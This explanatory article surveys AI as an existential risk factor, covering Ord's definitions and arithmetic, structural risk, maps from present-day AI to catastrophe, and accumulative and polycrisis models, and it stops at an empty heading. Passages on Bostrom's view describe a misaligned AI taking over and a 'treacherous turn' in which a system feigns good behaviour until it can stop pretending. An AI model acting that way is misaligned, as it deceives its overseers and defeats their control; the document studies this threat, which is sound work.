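# AI as an Existential Risk Factor

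## What an existential risk factor is

An existential risk factor is a condition or event that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could itself be one. Discussions of humanity's long-term survival usually treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible catastrophe in itself, in which a system more capable than people escapes their control. Some researchers argue that AI could also worsen other dangers by unsettling the balance between nuclear powers, making war between the strongest states more likely, or weakening the institutions and shared knowledge that societies rely on in a crisis. If they are right, AI could raise the chance of an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever escaped human control.

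The idea of a risk factor had circulated loosely for years before Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, made it more precise in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord set out to survey everything that might end humanity's prospects, from asteroids to engineered diseases, and needed a way to include dangers that do their damage through other dangers.

### Catastrophe, risk and factor

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Extinction is the most obvious case, but *The Precipice* lists two others: an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. As examples, Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that people might remain foragers forever on a ruined planet after a collapse, and that a dystopia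 could be a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian system controls everyone permanently.

Because the loss must be permanent, a dark age from which people eventually recover is not an existential catastrophe, however many die. Ord does not intend the word "humanity" to exclude the value of animals or of whatever succeeds our species, as a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* makes clear. Other philosophers define the term "existential catastrophe" differently, and Greaves complains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the field has neither full clarity nor uniform terminology about which events count. This ambiguity matters more for AI's indirect harms than for extinction, because extinction clearly destroys a species' potential, while a century of bad government does so only if no later generation could repair the damage.

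A risk factor comes earlier in the causal chain. *Existential risk factor*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, defines it as a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as one that decreases it.

An episode from the opening of Ord's book illustrates both risk factors and security factors. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped warning charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's ventilator had broken. Temperatures inside ranged from 45 to 60 °C, carbon dioxide was making crew members faint, and without radio contact nobody aboard knew whether war had begun. The captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and the political officer agreed. Ord thinks a launch would most likely have ended in full-scale nuclear war. A broken ventilator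 cannot itself destroy humanity's potential, but it plausibly made a launch more likely, which would make it a risk factor. The captain also needed the consent of the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who happened to be aboard B-59, and Arkhipov refused. The need for his consent was a security factor, because on any of the three other submarines in the group, the captain and political officer's consent would have been enough.

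Ord suggests that education, peace and prosperity may be security factors, but he also allows for variables that raise existential risk over part of their range and lower it over another. Economic growth, for example, might protect a poor world but endanger a rich one by speeding up the development of dangerous technology. AI may well be another such variable.

There is also some disagreement over whether a risk factor can be a direct threat as well. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four participants in a criticism contest wrote about the chapter on risk factors, describes such factors as changing the odds "without being a direct existential threat themselves". Read strictly, that would exclude AI, since AI might cause a catastrophe directly. Ord, however, treats climate change as both a direct risk and a risk factor. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) for *#72*, an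 episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he put the existential risk from climate change itself at about one in a thousand over the century, and separately guessed that its contribution as a risk factor was between 0.1% and 1%. AI can be both in the same way.

### The model from public health

Ord borrowed the idea of a risk factor from global health, the field he came from, where he had advised the World Health Organization and the World Bank on ethics. Health researchers count deaths by disease, such as lung cancer or heart attacks, but they also ask how much illness would vanish if nobody smoked. Smoking is not a disease, but it adds to the deaths from several. *Forecasting the effects of smoking prevalence scenarios on years of life lost* (GBD 2021 Tobacco Forecasting Collaborators, 2024) attributes more than 175 million deaths to smoking between 1990 and 2021.

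A similar table for existential risk has lines for asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Ord calls these lines silos. War between great powers doesn't fit neatly into any one silo, because it could lead to the use of nuclear weapons, speed up work on biological weapons and wreck the cooperation needed to address every other danger. Brian Tse had already compared great-power conflict to tobacco in *Risks from great power conflicts* (2018), an EA Global talk given two years before Ord's book. Ord added a way to quantify such a factor's effect on existential risk.

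### How to measure a factor

Ord's test is an imaginary button. Press it, and there will definitely be no great-power war this century, while the rest of the world carries on from where it is. How far does the total existential risk fall? The size of the drop is the factor's counterfactual contribution. War can go to zero in a thought experiment; for a factor that cannot, the natural floor is the lowest level anyone could achieve. As a formula:

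contribution of a factor = (total risk with the factor at its present level) − (total risk with the factor at its lowest achievable level)

A security factor is instead measured by how far total risk would fall if the factor rose from its present level to the highest achievable one.

Ord puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, or about 16.7%, and guesses that eliminating great-power war would remove about a tenth of it. That would lower total risk to 15%, so great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points. This figure can be compared with estimates for direct risks because they are in the same units. Ord considers the risk from asteroids far lower than 1%, so on these figures great-power war contributes more risk than asteroids do. The contributions of different factors need not add up to the total, since they overlap.

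These inputs are all one well-informed person's judgements, not measurements. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, let alone for unprecedented events. The subtraction is valid whatever numbers go into it, but it doesn't make those numbers more reliable.

A risk factor's contribution to total existential risk is the chance that it occurs multiplied by how much it raises the risk if it does. If, for illustration, the chance of a great-power war this century were one in two, Ord's figures would imply a total risk of 15% in a century without such a war and about 18.3% in a century with one. The difference is about 3.3 points, and half of that is the 1.7 points that great-power war contributes. A factor can therefore matter because it is likely or because it raises the risk a lot when it occurs.

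The same calculation shows how AI could add to existential risk through war. If the chance of war is 50% with some particular use of AI and would have been 40% without it, that use accounts for a tenth of the 3.3-point gap, or a third of a percentage point of existential risk. These numbers are invented, and the split between war and no war leaves out the fact that rivalry can be dangerous without any fighting. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats international tension as a risk factor in its own right. It notes that the world's nuclear stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, though the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. Ord's estimate of a tenth likewise includes the benefits of more cooperation and less building of weapons.

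Two independent disasters, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance, have only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of striking together, so the "double catastrophes" some people worry about are unlikely. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it is hard to get large numbers out of such cases. He puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at one in ten thousand per century. If there were a one-in-twenty chance of extreme climate change that made these pandemics ten times as dangerous, the interaction would add less than one in twenty thousand to the total risk. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is much higher, at one in thirty. If the ordinary strain of climate change on governments raised that risk by only a tenth, it would add one in three hundred, more than seventy times as much. Risk factors therefore add most of their risk by worsening dangers that are already large, since a modest increase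 in a large danger can outweigh a dramatic increase in a small one.

### Three ways AI can be involved

AI can bear on a catastrophe in quite different ways, and people who disagree about its risks are sometimes talking about different ones.

AI could directly cause an existential catastrophe if people build systems more intelligent than themselves, the systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and humanity loses control of its future. Researchers call such systems misaligned and the outcome an AI takeover. Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century covers only this scenario.

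AI can be a risk factor when people misuse it. In *The Precipice Revisited*, an update to *The Precipice*, Ord worries that language models will make it easier for malicious people to learn how to engineer and release new pathogens. Very few people want to do that, but as the number who could do it grows, so does the chance that one of them has the motive.

AI can contribute to a catastrophe by influencing someone else's decision. 80,000 Hours describes one such danger, in which a government believes that its rival is about to achieve a decisive advance in AI, one that might let the rival track or disable the government's nuclear arsenal. Fearing that it will soon be defenceless, the government attacks first. Writers on AI policy call this structural risk, meaning risk that arises because a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. Structural risk doesn't require misuse or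 malfunction, so the government might attack even if the rival's AI worked as intended or did not exist yet.

The pathogen and the attack are both indirect paths in which AI makes another danger more likely, so AI is a risk factor in each, but they call for different remedies. Ord thinks language models will increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers remove the relevant abilities from future systems. Removing those abilities would not help the frightened government, whose problem is the balance of power and what it believes about its rival's intentions. Making AI systems obey their owners perfectly would not help it either, and might make a rival's lead look more alarming.

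### Compared with what?

A risk factor's contribution is the difference between two worlds, one with the factor and one without it, so an estimate means little unless it describes both. Tobacco researchers routinely describe both. *Forecasting the effects of smoking prevalence scenarios on years of life lost* compares a reference scenario, which carries past trends forward to 2050, with one in which smoking ended in 2023, which gives the largest possible health benefit. Smoking will not stop overnight, but a world without it is easy to picture because the same people would live in the same towns and go to the same hospitals.

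Great-power war is already a harder case, because Ord's button abolishes it without specifying how. The estimate of a tenth assumes that the resulting peace is cooperative, but a single empire that had conquered all its rivals would also have ended great-power war, and might be the world in chains.

This problem is worse for AI, because "no AI" is neither realistic nor clearly defined. The term "AI" covers spam filters, chatbots and the software that guides weapons. It also covers AlphaFold, which DeepMind used to predict and publish the structures of 200 million proteins. Biologists had previously worked out about 50,000, according to Ord. Without any AI, the world would lose some of its defences as well as some of its dangers, and no government could bring that about. Setting AI to zero therefore gives a number that is hard to interpret and of little use to decision-makers.

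A claim about AI as a risk factor therefore needs a narrower comparison, and the choice of comparison can change the answer. One option is a world where AI advances more slowly. If AI slowed everywhere, governments would have more time to negotiate and less reason to fear a sudden defeat. But if it slowed in only one country, that country might fall behind and its government might fear defeat more, so the comparison needs to specify who slows down.

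Another candidate for comparison is a world that keeps AI out of nuclear command, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and order launches. 80,000 Hours expects pressure to add AI to these systems to speed up data processing and decisions, and warns that AI systems can behave unexpectedly in new environments. This comparison is fairly easy to define and isolates one danger, but it leaves out the risk that a government attacks because it fears its rival's next breakthrough.

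The comparison might also be with the same technology under better governance. Most policymakers probably have something closest to this in mind, but it is the vaguest of the three comparisons until someone specifies which rules, which countries and how well they enforce them. A law that made companies test their models for help with pathogens would affect the risk of bioterrorism but hardly affect the arms race. An agreement between the United States and China to limit military uses of AI might do the reverse.

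## The case for treating AI as a risk factor, and how it widened AI strategy

For several years after 2014, most strategy for reducing existential risk from AI focused on one danger, a misaligned system far more intelligent than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described that danger at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument started from the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI system goals that match what people want. It also assumed that superintelligence would probably arrive in a sudden jump.

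Adamczewski argues in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* that much of the case for AI risk depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. A system that leapt far ahead of every rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to take over the world. Its developers could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error, because they might not survive the first serious error. The system might also behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn. If progress were gradual, weaker systems would probably attempt such deceptions and fail, which would give people some warning.

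Strategists who accepted this picture had a fairly short list of priorities: work out who was likely to build superintelligence first, help those groups make it safe, and keep a race from pushing them to cut corners. Politics mattered mostly where it affected those efforts. The picture offered much less guidance about AI that stayed under control and never became superintelligent, but still upset the balance between nuclear powers or made it easier for a government to watch its citizens.

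Adamczewski found that by the end of the decade people were giving several other reasons to worry about AI. Someone might misuse it, it might make war between great powers more likely, or competition might gradually force people to give up things they value in order to win, a process known as value erosion. None of these arguments depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Adamczewski's reservations were that their proponents had worked them out in less detail than Bostrom had worked out his, and that the harms were rarely existential in scale. Ord's concept of a risk factor answers the second reservation, since a war can raise the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one, but it doesn't address the first.

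### Looking further back along the causal chain

Two political scientists, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), made the fullest early case for the wider view in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They described how a technology can make a disaster more likely without causing it directly. They wrote about harm from AI in general and did not use the term "existential risk factor", but later writers on risk factors borrowed heavily from them.

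Zwetsloot and Dafoe began with the two usual headings for AI's dangers, misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, for instance to fake a politician's voice. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. They objected that both headings direct attention to the last link in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The remedies that come to mind then apply to that link too. Governments write ethical guidelines for engineers, restrict obviously dangerous tools and punish culprits. Often the chain is much longer, and somebody could have broken it earlier.

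Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. Europe's armies in 1914 relied on railways to reach the front, and the timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though many of the decisions that led to it were defensive. The railways worked as intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. One contested case can show how a technology might raise the risk of war while working properly, but not how often this happens.

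Zwetsloot and Dafoe call their alternative a structural perspective. Social scientists use "structure" to mean the circumstances and incentives that people face, as opposed to the choices they make. To tell whether structure matters in a given case, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the danger would largely disappear if one agent behaved differently, such as a malicious person having better motives or a careless engineer taking more care. They argue that in many situations the level of risk would stay roughly the same. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off.

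A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters for policy. Suppose that each of ten AI companies has an independent 5% chance of causing a serious accident because it neglects safety to keep up with the others. The chance of at least one accident is then about 40%. Making one company perfectly careful lowers that chance only to about 37%, while a rule that halves the risk at all ten lowers it to about 22%. The careful company may also lose business to less careful rivals, which could erase even this small gain.

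The test concerns the level of risk. A single person can still decide the outcome on a particular day, as Vasili Arkhipov probably did aboard the submarine B-59, but that standoff would have been dangerous whoever was on board.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe then distinguish two directions of influence. One is that AI can change the structure in which people act. In their leading example, a government escalates a crisis because it fears AI has left its nuclear arsenal exposed, even if the fighting that follows involves no AI. They see a similar problem in computer security. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states will feel more pressure to break into one another's networks in advance, and a rival that discovers the intrusion may not be able to tell whether it is defensive. Outside the military, AI could favour large companies over small ones or make it more attractive to replace workers with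 machines.

Structure can also change how people build and use AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

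Within a country, regulators and courts can change such incentives for every company at once, but no authority can do the same for states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. A government in that position might understand the dangers and still go ahead. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore want policymakers to spend more time on shared norms and international institutions. They offer as precedents the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

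The essay argues for asking certain questions, but its authors do not claim to have answered them. They say it "remains to be seen" how plausible the nuclear scenario is. They add that a structural perspective could reveal benefits from AI that people would otherwise overlook, but leave those for others to explore.

### Three perspectives on advanced AI

In 2020, Dafoe combined this argument with Ord's concept of a risk factor by distinguishing three perspectives on advanced AI. The superintelligence perspective is the familiar one, in which one or a few systems surpass humanity. The ecology perspective involves many kinds of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies, which together can do things that people cannot. From the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and ordinary systems can change how countries fight, companies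 compete and governments control their populations.

These perspectives are compatible, and Dafoe thought each was useful. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, but a catastrophe could also happen without one. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change, and it is hard to name one person who could have prevented any of them by behaving better. Dafoe expected the ecology and general-purpose-technology perspectives to be particularly good at revealing existential risk factors. Possible factors included sensors and cyberweapons that destabilise nuclear deterrence, shifts in power that tempt states to fight, and a decline in democracies' ability to deliberate. Some of the same processes could also cause a catastrophe directly, for example if surveillance made a totalitarian government impossible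 to remove.

Like Ord, Dafoe compared risk factors to smoking, and argued that policies to reduce smoking may do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy. The comparison can't establish that AI's indirect effects deserve more attention than its direct ones, because nobody has a count for AI comparable to epidemiologists' count of deaths from smoking.

Strategists' priorities depend on which perspective they find most convincing. Someone who expects a sudden superintelligence has reason to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it and on the technical problem of making it safe. Someone who expects danger from many directions will want to work on a much broader range of problems, with experts on antitrust law and nuclear command as well as machine learning. Dafoe favoured the broader approach but recognised that priorities are harder to set when almost any problem in social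 science might bear on humanity's survival.

Dafoe also doubted that researchers could solve these problems many years in advance. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and the physicist Leo Szilard later drew on the idea to anticipate some of the political consequences. But the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on misunderstandings, espionage and the personalities of a few officials, which no one could have planned for. Dafoe guessed that around 80% of the value of research on AI governance came from the expertise, contacts and credibility that people gained by doing it, rather than the answers they published. If he is right, the wider view changed strategy mainly by changing who would be ready to advise a government in a crisis.

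### A map from present-day AI to existential risk

The computer scientists Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) drew the connections in more detail in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They wanted to bring together two groups of researchers who rarely read each other's work. One group studied the harm that AI was already doing, such as spreading disinformation, while the other studied threats to humanity's survival and mostly assumed AI at least as capable as a human. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen considered only AI that already existed or that developers had a clear path to building, and argued that even this AI could make existential catastrophes more likely.

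Much of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper is about power between states, between states and companies, and between states and citizens. They worry that states' fear of falling behind, whether or not it is justified, could start an AI arms race, which could make cooperation harder and encourage governments to neglect safety. As an example of corporate power, they describe the response to Australia's 2021 proposal to make platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the parties reached an agreement. Companies with that much leverage may be able to resist regulation that the public needs. The concern for citizens is surveillance. The paper cites research by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found that AI surveillance was spreading faster than experts had generally understood,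 in democracies as well as autocracies.

The rest concerns information and computer security. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, and a system that maximises the time users spend on a site may favour material that makes them angry. Convincing fakes also make it possible for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The two authors fear that a public with no agreed facts will respond badly to a pandemic or to climate change. They treat computer security, unlike the other topics, as important only through its effect on relations between states.

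Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen then draw a diagram with AI on the left, existential risks on the right and arrows between them coloured by the kind of causal connection.

| Connection | Where it starts | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Relations between states | Misaligned AI, because developers neglect safety; other dangers, because governments divert resources |
| Great-power war | Relations between states | Nuclear and biological weapons |
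| Malicious use | AI itself | Engineered pathogens; disinformation on social media |
| Emissions from training models | AI itself | Climate change |
| Surveillance | Relations between states and citizens | The chance of a stable repressive regime |
| Lobbying and regulation | Relations between states and companies | Political decisions about any danger |
| Changes in collective behaviour | Social media | Pandemics, climate change and political decisions about any danger |

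One row also bears on AI takeover, the danger that dominated earlier thinking. If states or companies get used to neglecting safety while their systems are fairly weak, they may keep neglecting it when they build much more powerful ones. So even someone who cares only about misaligned superintelligence has a reason to care about relations between the United States and China.

The paper acknowledges that its diagram has no numbers. It observes that relations between states affect five of its six sources of risk, while surveillance affects only one, which might suggest that relations between states deserve more research. But it calls such comparisons "speculative at best". Counting arrows is a poor guide to importance, because surveillance's only arrow leads straight to a permanent repressive regime, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. The arrow for emissions rests partly on a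 2019 estimate that training one language model releases about 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Models have grown since then, but for emissions from training to destroy humanity's potential, they would have to change the climate far more than 300 tonnes could.

Long causal chains raise a similar problem. AI may increase polarisation, polarisation may paralyse a legislature, a paralysed legislature may neglect pandemic preparedness, and that neglect may turn an outbreak into a catastrophe. Each step is plausible, but if each had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would happen about one time in sixteen. Many such chains may exist, so their combined contribution to risk could still be large, but a diagram can't show whether it is.

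Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also set aside AI's benefits, though they note that these could be considerable. AI that helps a terrorist design a pathogen may also help a laboratory design the vaccine. Their map therefore gives good reasons to think that AI can raise existential risk by several routes, but it doesn't show whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

### What changed in practice

Those who worried about misuse already consulted biologists, and those who worried about accidents consulted engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that AI policy should also involve social scientists and historians, who study how wars and other disasters happen without anyone intending them. Some social scientists have since become involved. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which has nominees from more than 30 countries on its advisory panel, includes the economist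 Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson among its senior advisers, as well as many computer scientists. Bucknall led one of its chapters.

Researchers also tried to make the idea more exact, often with tools from the study of complex systems. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) uses these tools to analyse dangers that emerge from the way whole societies adopt AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) covers what happens when many AI systems interact. One of its examples is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another's trades and made share prices fall suddenly. Such a feedback loop can occur even if each program follows its instructions. According to the paper, feedback loops can also lead to military conflict, and instability is expected to increase as fast-moving AI agents become more common. Financial exchanges can suspend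 trading when prices fall too quickly, but hostile armies have no equivalent institution to halt an escalation.

The idea also came up in work on classifying AI risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks from earlier publications, tried an existing classification on a sample of 100 risks and then revised it. The revision added subcategories that included "race dynamics and competitive pressure" and "governance failure". Both are conditions that make other harms more likely, rather than things an AI system does, so a list of AI's dangers now included some of its risk factors.

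Priorities also seem to have shifted, at least among longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of present decisions on the distant future. An EA Forum essay on longtermists' changing priorities describes a shift over several years from dangers that would kill everyone to others, especially extreme concentration of power. In the essay's comments, William MacAskill, a philosopher who has written about the long-term future, reported a survey taken at the Existential Security Summit. The 16 respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first and misaligned AI second, while AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making tied for third. The sample was small and probably self-selected, so it is weak evidence about anyone else's views. MacAskill also estimated that, despite this ranking, longtermist communities still devote ten to a hundred times as much money and labour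 to AI safety as to the concentration of power.

Arguments about structure explain only part of this. The essay gives other explanations, including that alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago and that progress in AI has been continuous, which leaves ambitious people time to seize control of it. The author also suspects a social motive, because many people who find extinction hard to believe in do worry about concentrated power, which makes that worry a better basis for a coalition.

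Official assessments of AI have been slower to cover the indirect paths to existential catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which closely resemble misuse, accident and structure. The systemic section included labour markets, the environment, privacy and copyright. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reduced it to labour markets and human autonomy. Under autonomy, they discuss whether reliance on AI weakens critical thinking, which has some bearing on how well a society would handle a crisis. Neither the 2026 chapter on risks nor its systemic section has a heading for nuclear stability or war between great powers.

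The omission follows from Bengio and colleagues' decision, after wide consultation, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities. They expect a United Nations scientific panel to help cover AI's broader effects. The narrower scope helps a document that must summarise evidence, because a model's ability to write malicious code is easier to measure than its influence on a future crisis over Taiwan. But the case for treating AI as a risk factor depends heavily on dangers of the second kind, which are the hardest to measure.

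AI developers face a related difficulty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. The paper lists structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. Dafoe, who had joined the company by 2025, is a co-author, and the paper defines structural risks much as he had in 2019. Such a risk arises from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

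Shah and colleagues then leave structural risks out of their plan. They consider them "a much bigger category" in which each risk often needs its own solution, and they think a developer is badly placed to provide solutions that may require new norms or institutions. This fits the theory, since Google DeepMind cannot alone prevent a risk that no single agent can prevent. They expect their technical work to help indirectly. For example, if developers learn to make models reliably follow a given set of rules, governments will have more options when deciding which rules to impose. Even so, a company can accept that structural risks exist and still have no plan for them, which leaves governments to deal with whatever remains.

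Some critics think regulation still depends on the older way of thinking. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that most frameworks for governing AI assume a simple line from cause to harm, with a rule placed somewhere along it. A system that regulators classify as low-risk may become dangerous when companies' incentives change, even if the software stays the same. Rules can also shift a risk to where fewer people are watching. This criticism would be more useful to regulators if it identified specific rules that had failed in this way.

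### Is "structural risk" a useful category?

The success of the term "structural risk" created a problem, because almost every harm from AI has something to do with incentives and is therefore partly structural. Calling a risk structural thus conveys very little. For example, the Uber crash was an accident because nobody wanted it to happen, but the engineers also made a reckless choice under competitive pressure.

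Some supporters of the idea accept that the category is enormous. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, holds that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. On this view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but plenty of people will accept a small chance of doing so for a large personal benefit. Krueger thinks that "accident" makes the result sound unforeseeable and "misuse" suggests a villain, when the most likely cause is negligence that everyone could foresee.

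Several readers defended the older terms. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, wanted some way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one whose makers intended it, since newcomers often assume that only the second is possible. But Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. For example, two countries might fight a war with AI systems that obey their generals, and wipe out humanity in the crossfire. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the Google DeepMind plan, thought Krueger had the connotations backwards. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" can suggest that nobody in particular did anything wrong. Krueger conceded the point, but replied that a word that implies developers are to blame may lead people to think that more careful developers would be enough, and to overlook the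 incentives that reward carelessness.

Writers also disagree about what "structural risk" means. Shah and colleagues require several agents, none of whom could have prevented the harm alone. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) defines structural risks more loosely, as those that stem from interactions within the surrounding system, including the rules that shape people's incentives. It also describes how such interactions can magnify the harm from people who misuse AI tools when making decisions under uncertainty. Under this definition, one decision-maker's misuse could be part of a structural risk even if that person could have prevented the harm by taking more care.

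*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, gives the most helpful reply. It interprets Zwetsloot and Dafoe as treating structure as a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk, not as a category of risks separate from accidents and misuse. On this reading, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger and how much changing them would reduce it.

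Whittlestone and a co-author think the perspective picks out two groups of risks worth naming. In the first, the danger comes from AI but incentives help to cause it, as when competition leads companies to hand increasing control to systems they do not fully understand. In the second, the immediate danger need not involve AI, but AI has made it more likely. An example is a nuclear war that begins because AI has exposed one side's missiles. This second group is very close to AI as a risk factor, in Ord's terminology. Krueger, despite the complaints about accident and misuse, thought the distinction between the two groups quite valuable.

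One of the two authors later went further and decided that the abstraction was mostly unnecessary. That author wrote in the comments that when something goes wrong, the causes are malice, incompetence, incentives or some mixture of them, and that it is enough to keep all of these in mind.

The case for treating AI as a risk factor doesn't depend on calling the risk structural, since AI can make a catastrophe more likely through misuse as well as through incentives. Calling a path to catastrophe structural affects who is likely to study it and which remedies they will think of first, but not how much risk it adds.

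## The view that many smaller AI harms could add up to a catastrophe

Most of the arrows on Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's map lead from AI to dangers that people already feared, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Some philosophers argue that enough of AI's lesser harms, such as fraud, unemployment, surveillance and disinformation, could together cause a catastrophe of their own and destroy humanity's long-term potential. These harms usually count as problems for AI ethics because none of them could do that alone.

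### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024, later published in *Philosophical Studies*) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is the familiar one, in which a superintelligent system abruptly kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. According to the accumulative hypothesis, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society might have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

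The hypotheses differ in where disruption starts and how it spreads. A superintelligence would be a single source of disruption with access to nearly everything, and it would grow stronger as it gained resources. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems with limited reach each disrupt the parts of society that use them, and these disruptions worsen one another where those parts are connected. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which greenhouse gas emissions that seem minor individually are significant in total.

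Small failures can already spread through an electricity grid, where the loss of one power station may overload others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex and tightly connected systems are prone to disasters that begin with minor faults. Variety and spare capacity offer some protection, but they tend to look wasteful in the short term. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that AI-driven optimisation could remove both. For example, a region that plants only the crop its software recommends may have better harvests until a disease kills that crop.

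Kasirzadeh's main scenario is a thought experiment called the "perfect storm MISTER", named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one. Both democracies and autocracies practise mass surveillance, and fake material is so widespread that rational public debate is nearly impossible.

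Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to work together to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make errors that would have mattered less in calmer times. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

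The scenario shows how such harms could connect, but they are small only in comparison with extinction. Losing 40% of jobs would be an enormous economic upheaval, and a simultaneous attack on the power supplies of three continents would be a major shock. Because these harms are so large, the scenario gives less support to the idea that a small shock could bring down a weakened civilization.

### The polycrisis model

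Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a similar danger with fewer dramatic events. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely, much as NASA studies how a space mission might fail without expecting it to.

The model starts from three assumptions about the coming decades, which together rule out the usual story of a sudden AI takeover:

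- Power remains spread among many people, governments and companies, so no one can safely defy the united opposition of the rest of the world.
- AI speeds up social and technological change, but people can still follow what is happening, at least with the help of AI tools.
- AI agents become common, but none has unlimited ambitions, unlike the imaginary "paperclip maximiser" that conquers the world to make more paperclips.

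Bales also assumes that AI becomes much more capable and widespread. These assumptions describe only the starting conditions, so power can still become extremely concentrated later in the model.

Bales then makes three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, accidents, disinformation and inequality. The second is that these harms will interact and do much more damage together than the sum of what each would have done alone. The third is that the combined damage will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

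The argument depends mostly on the claim that harms interact. Bales supports this claim by arguing that, in general, some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with others. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Wealthy people can buy private medical care and live in gated communities, so the people with the most power to fix a problem may have little reason to. Disinformation can make it harder to agree on what the problem is. Inequality can also cause political unrest, and Bales describes this last route in enough detail to examine each step.

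### From lost jobs to a weaker state

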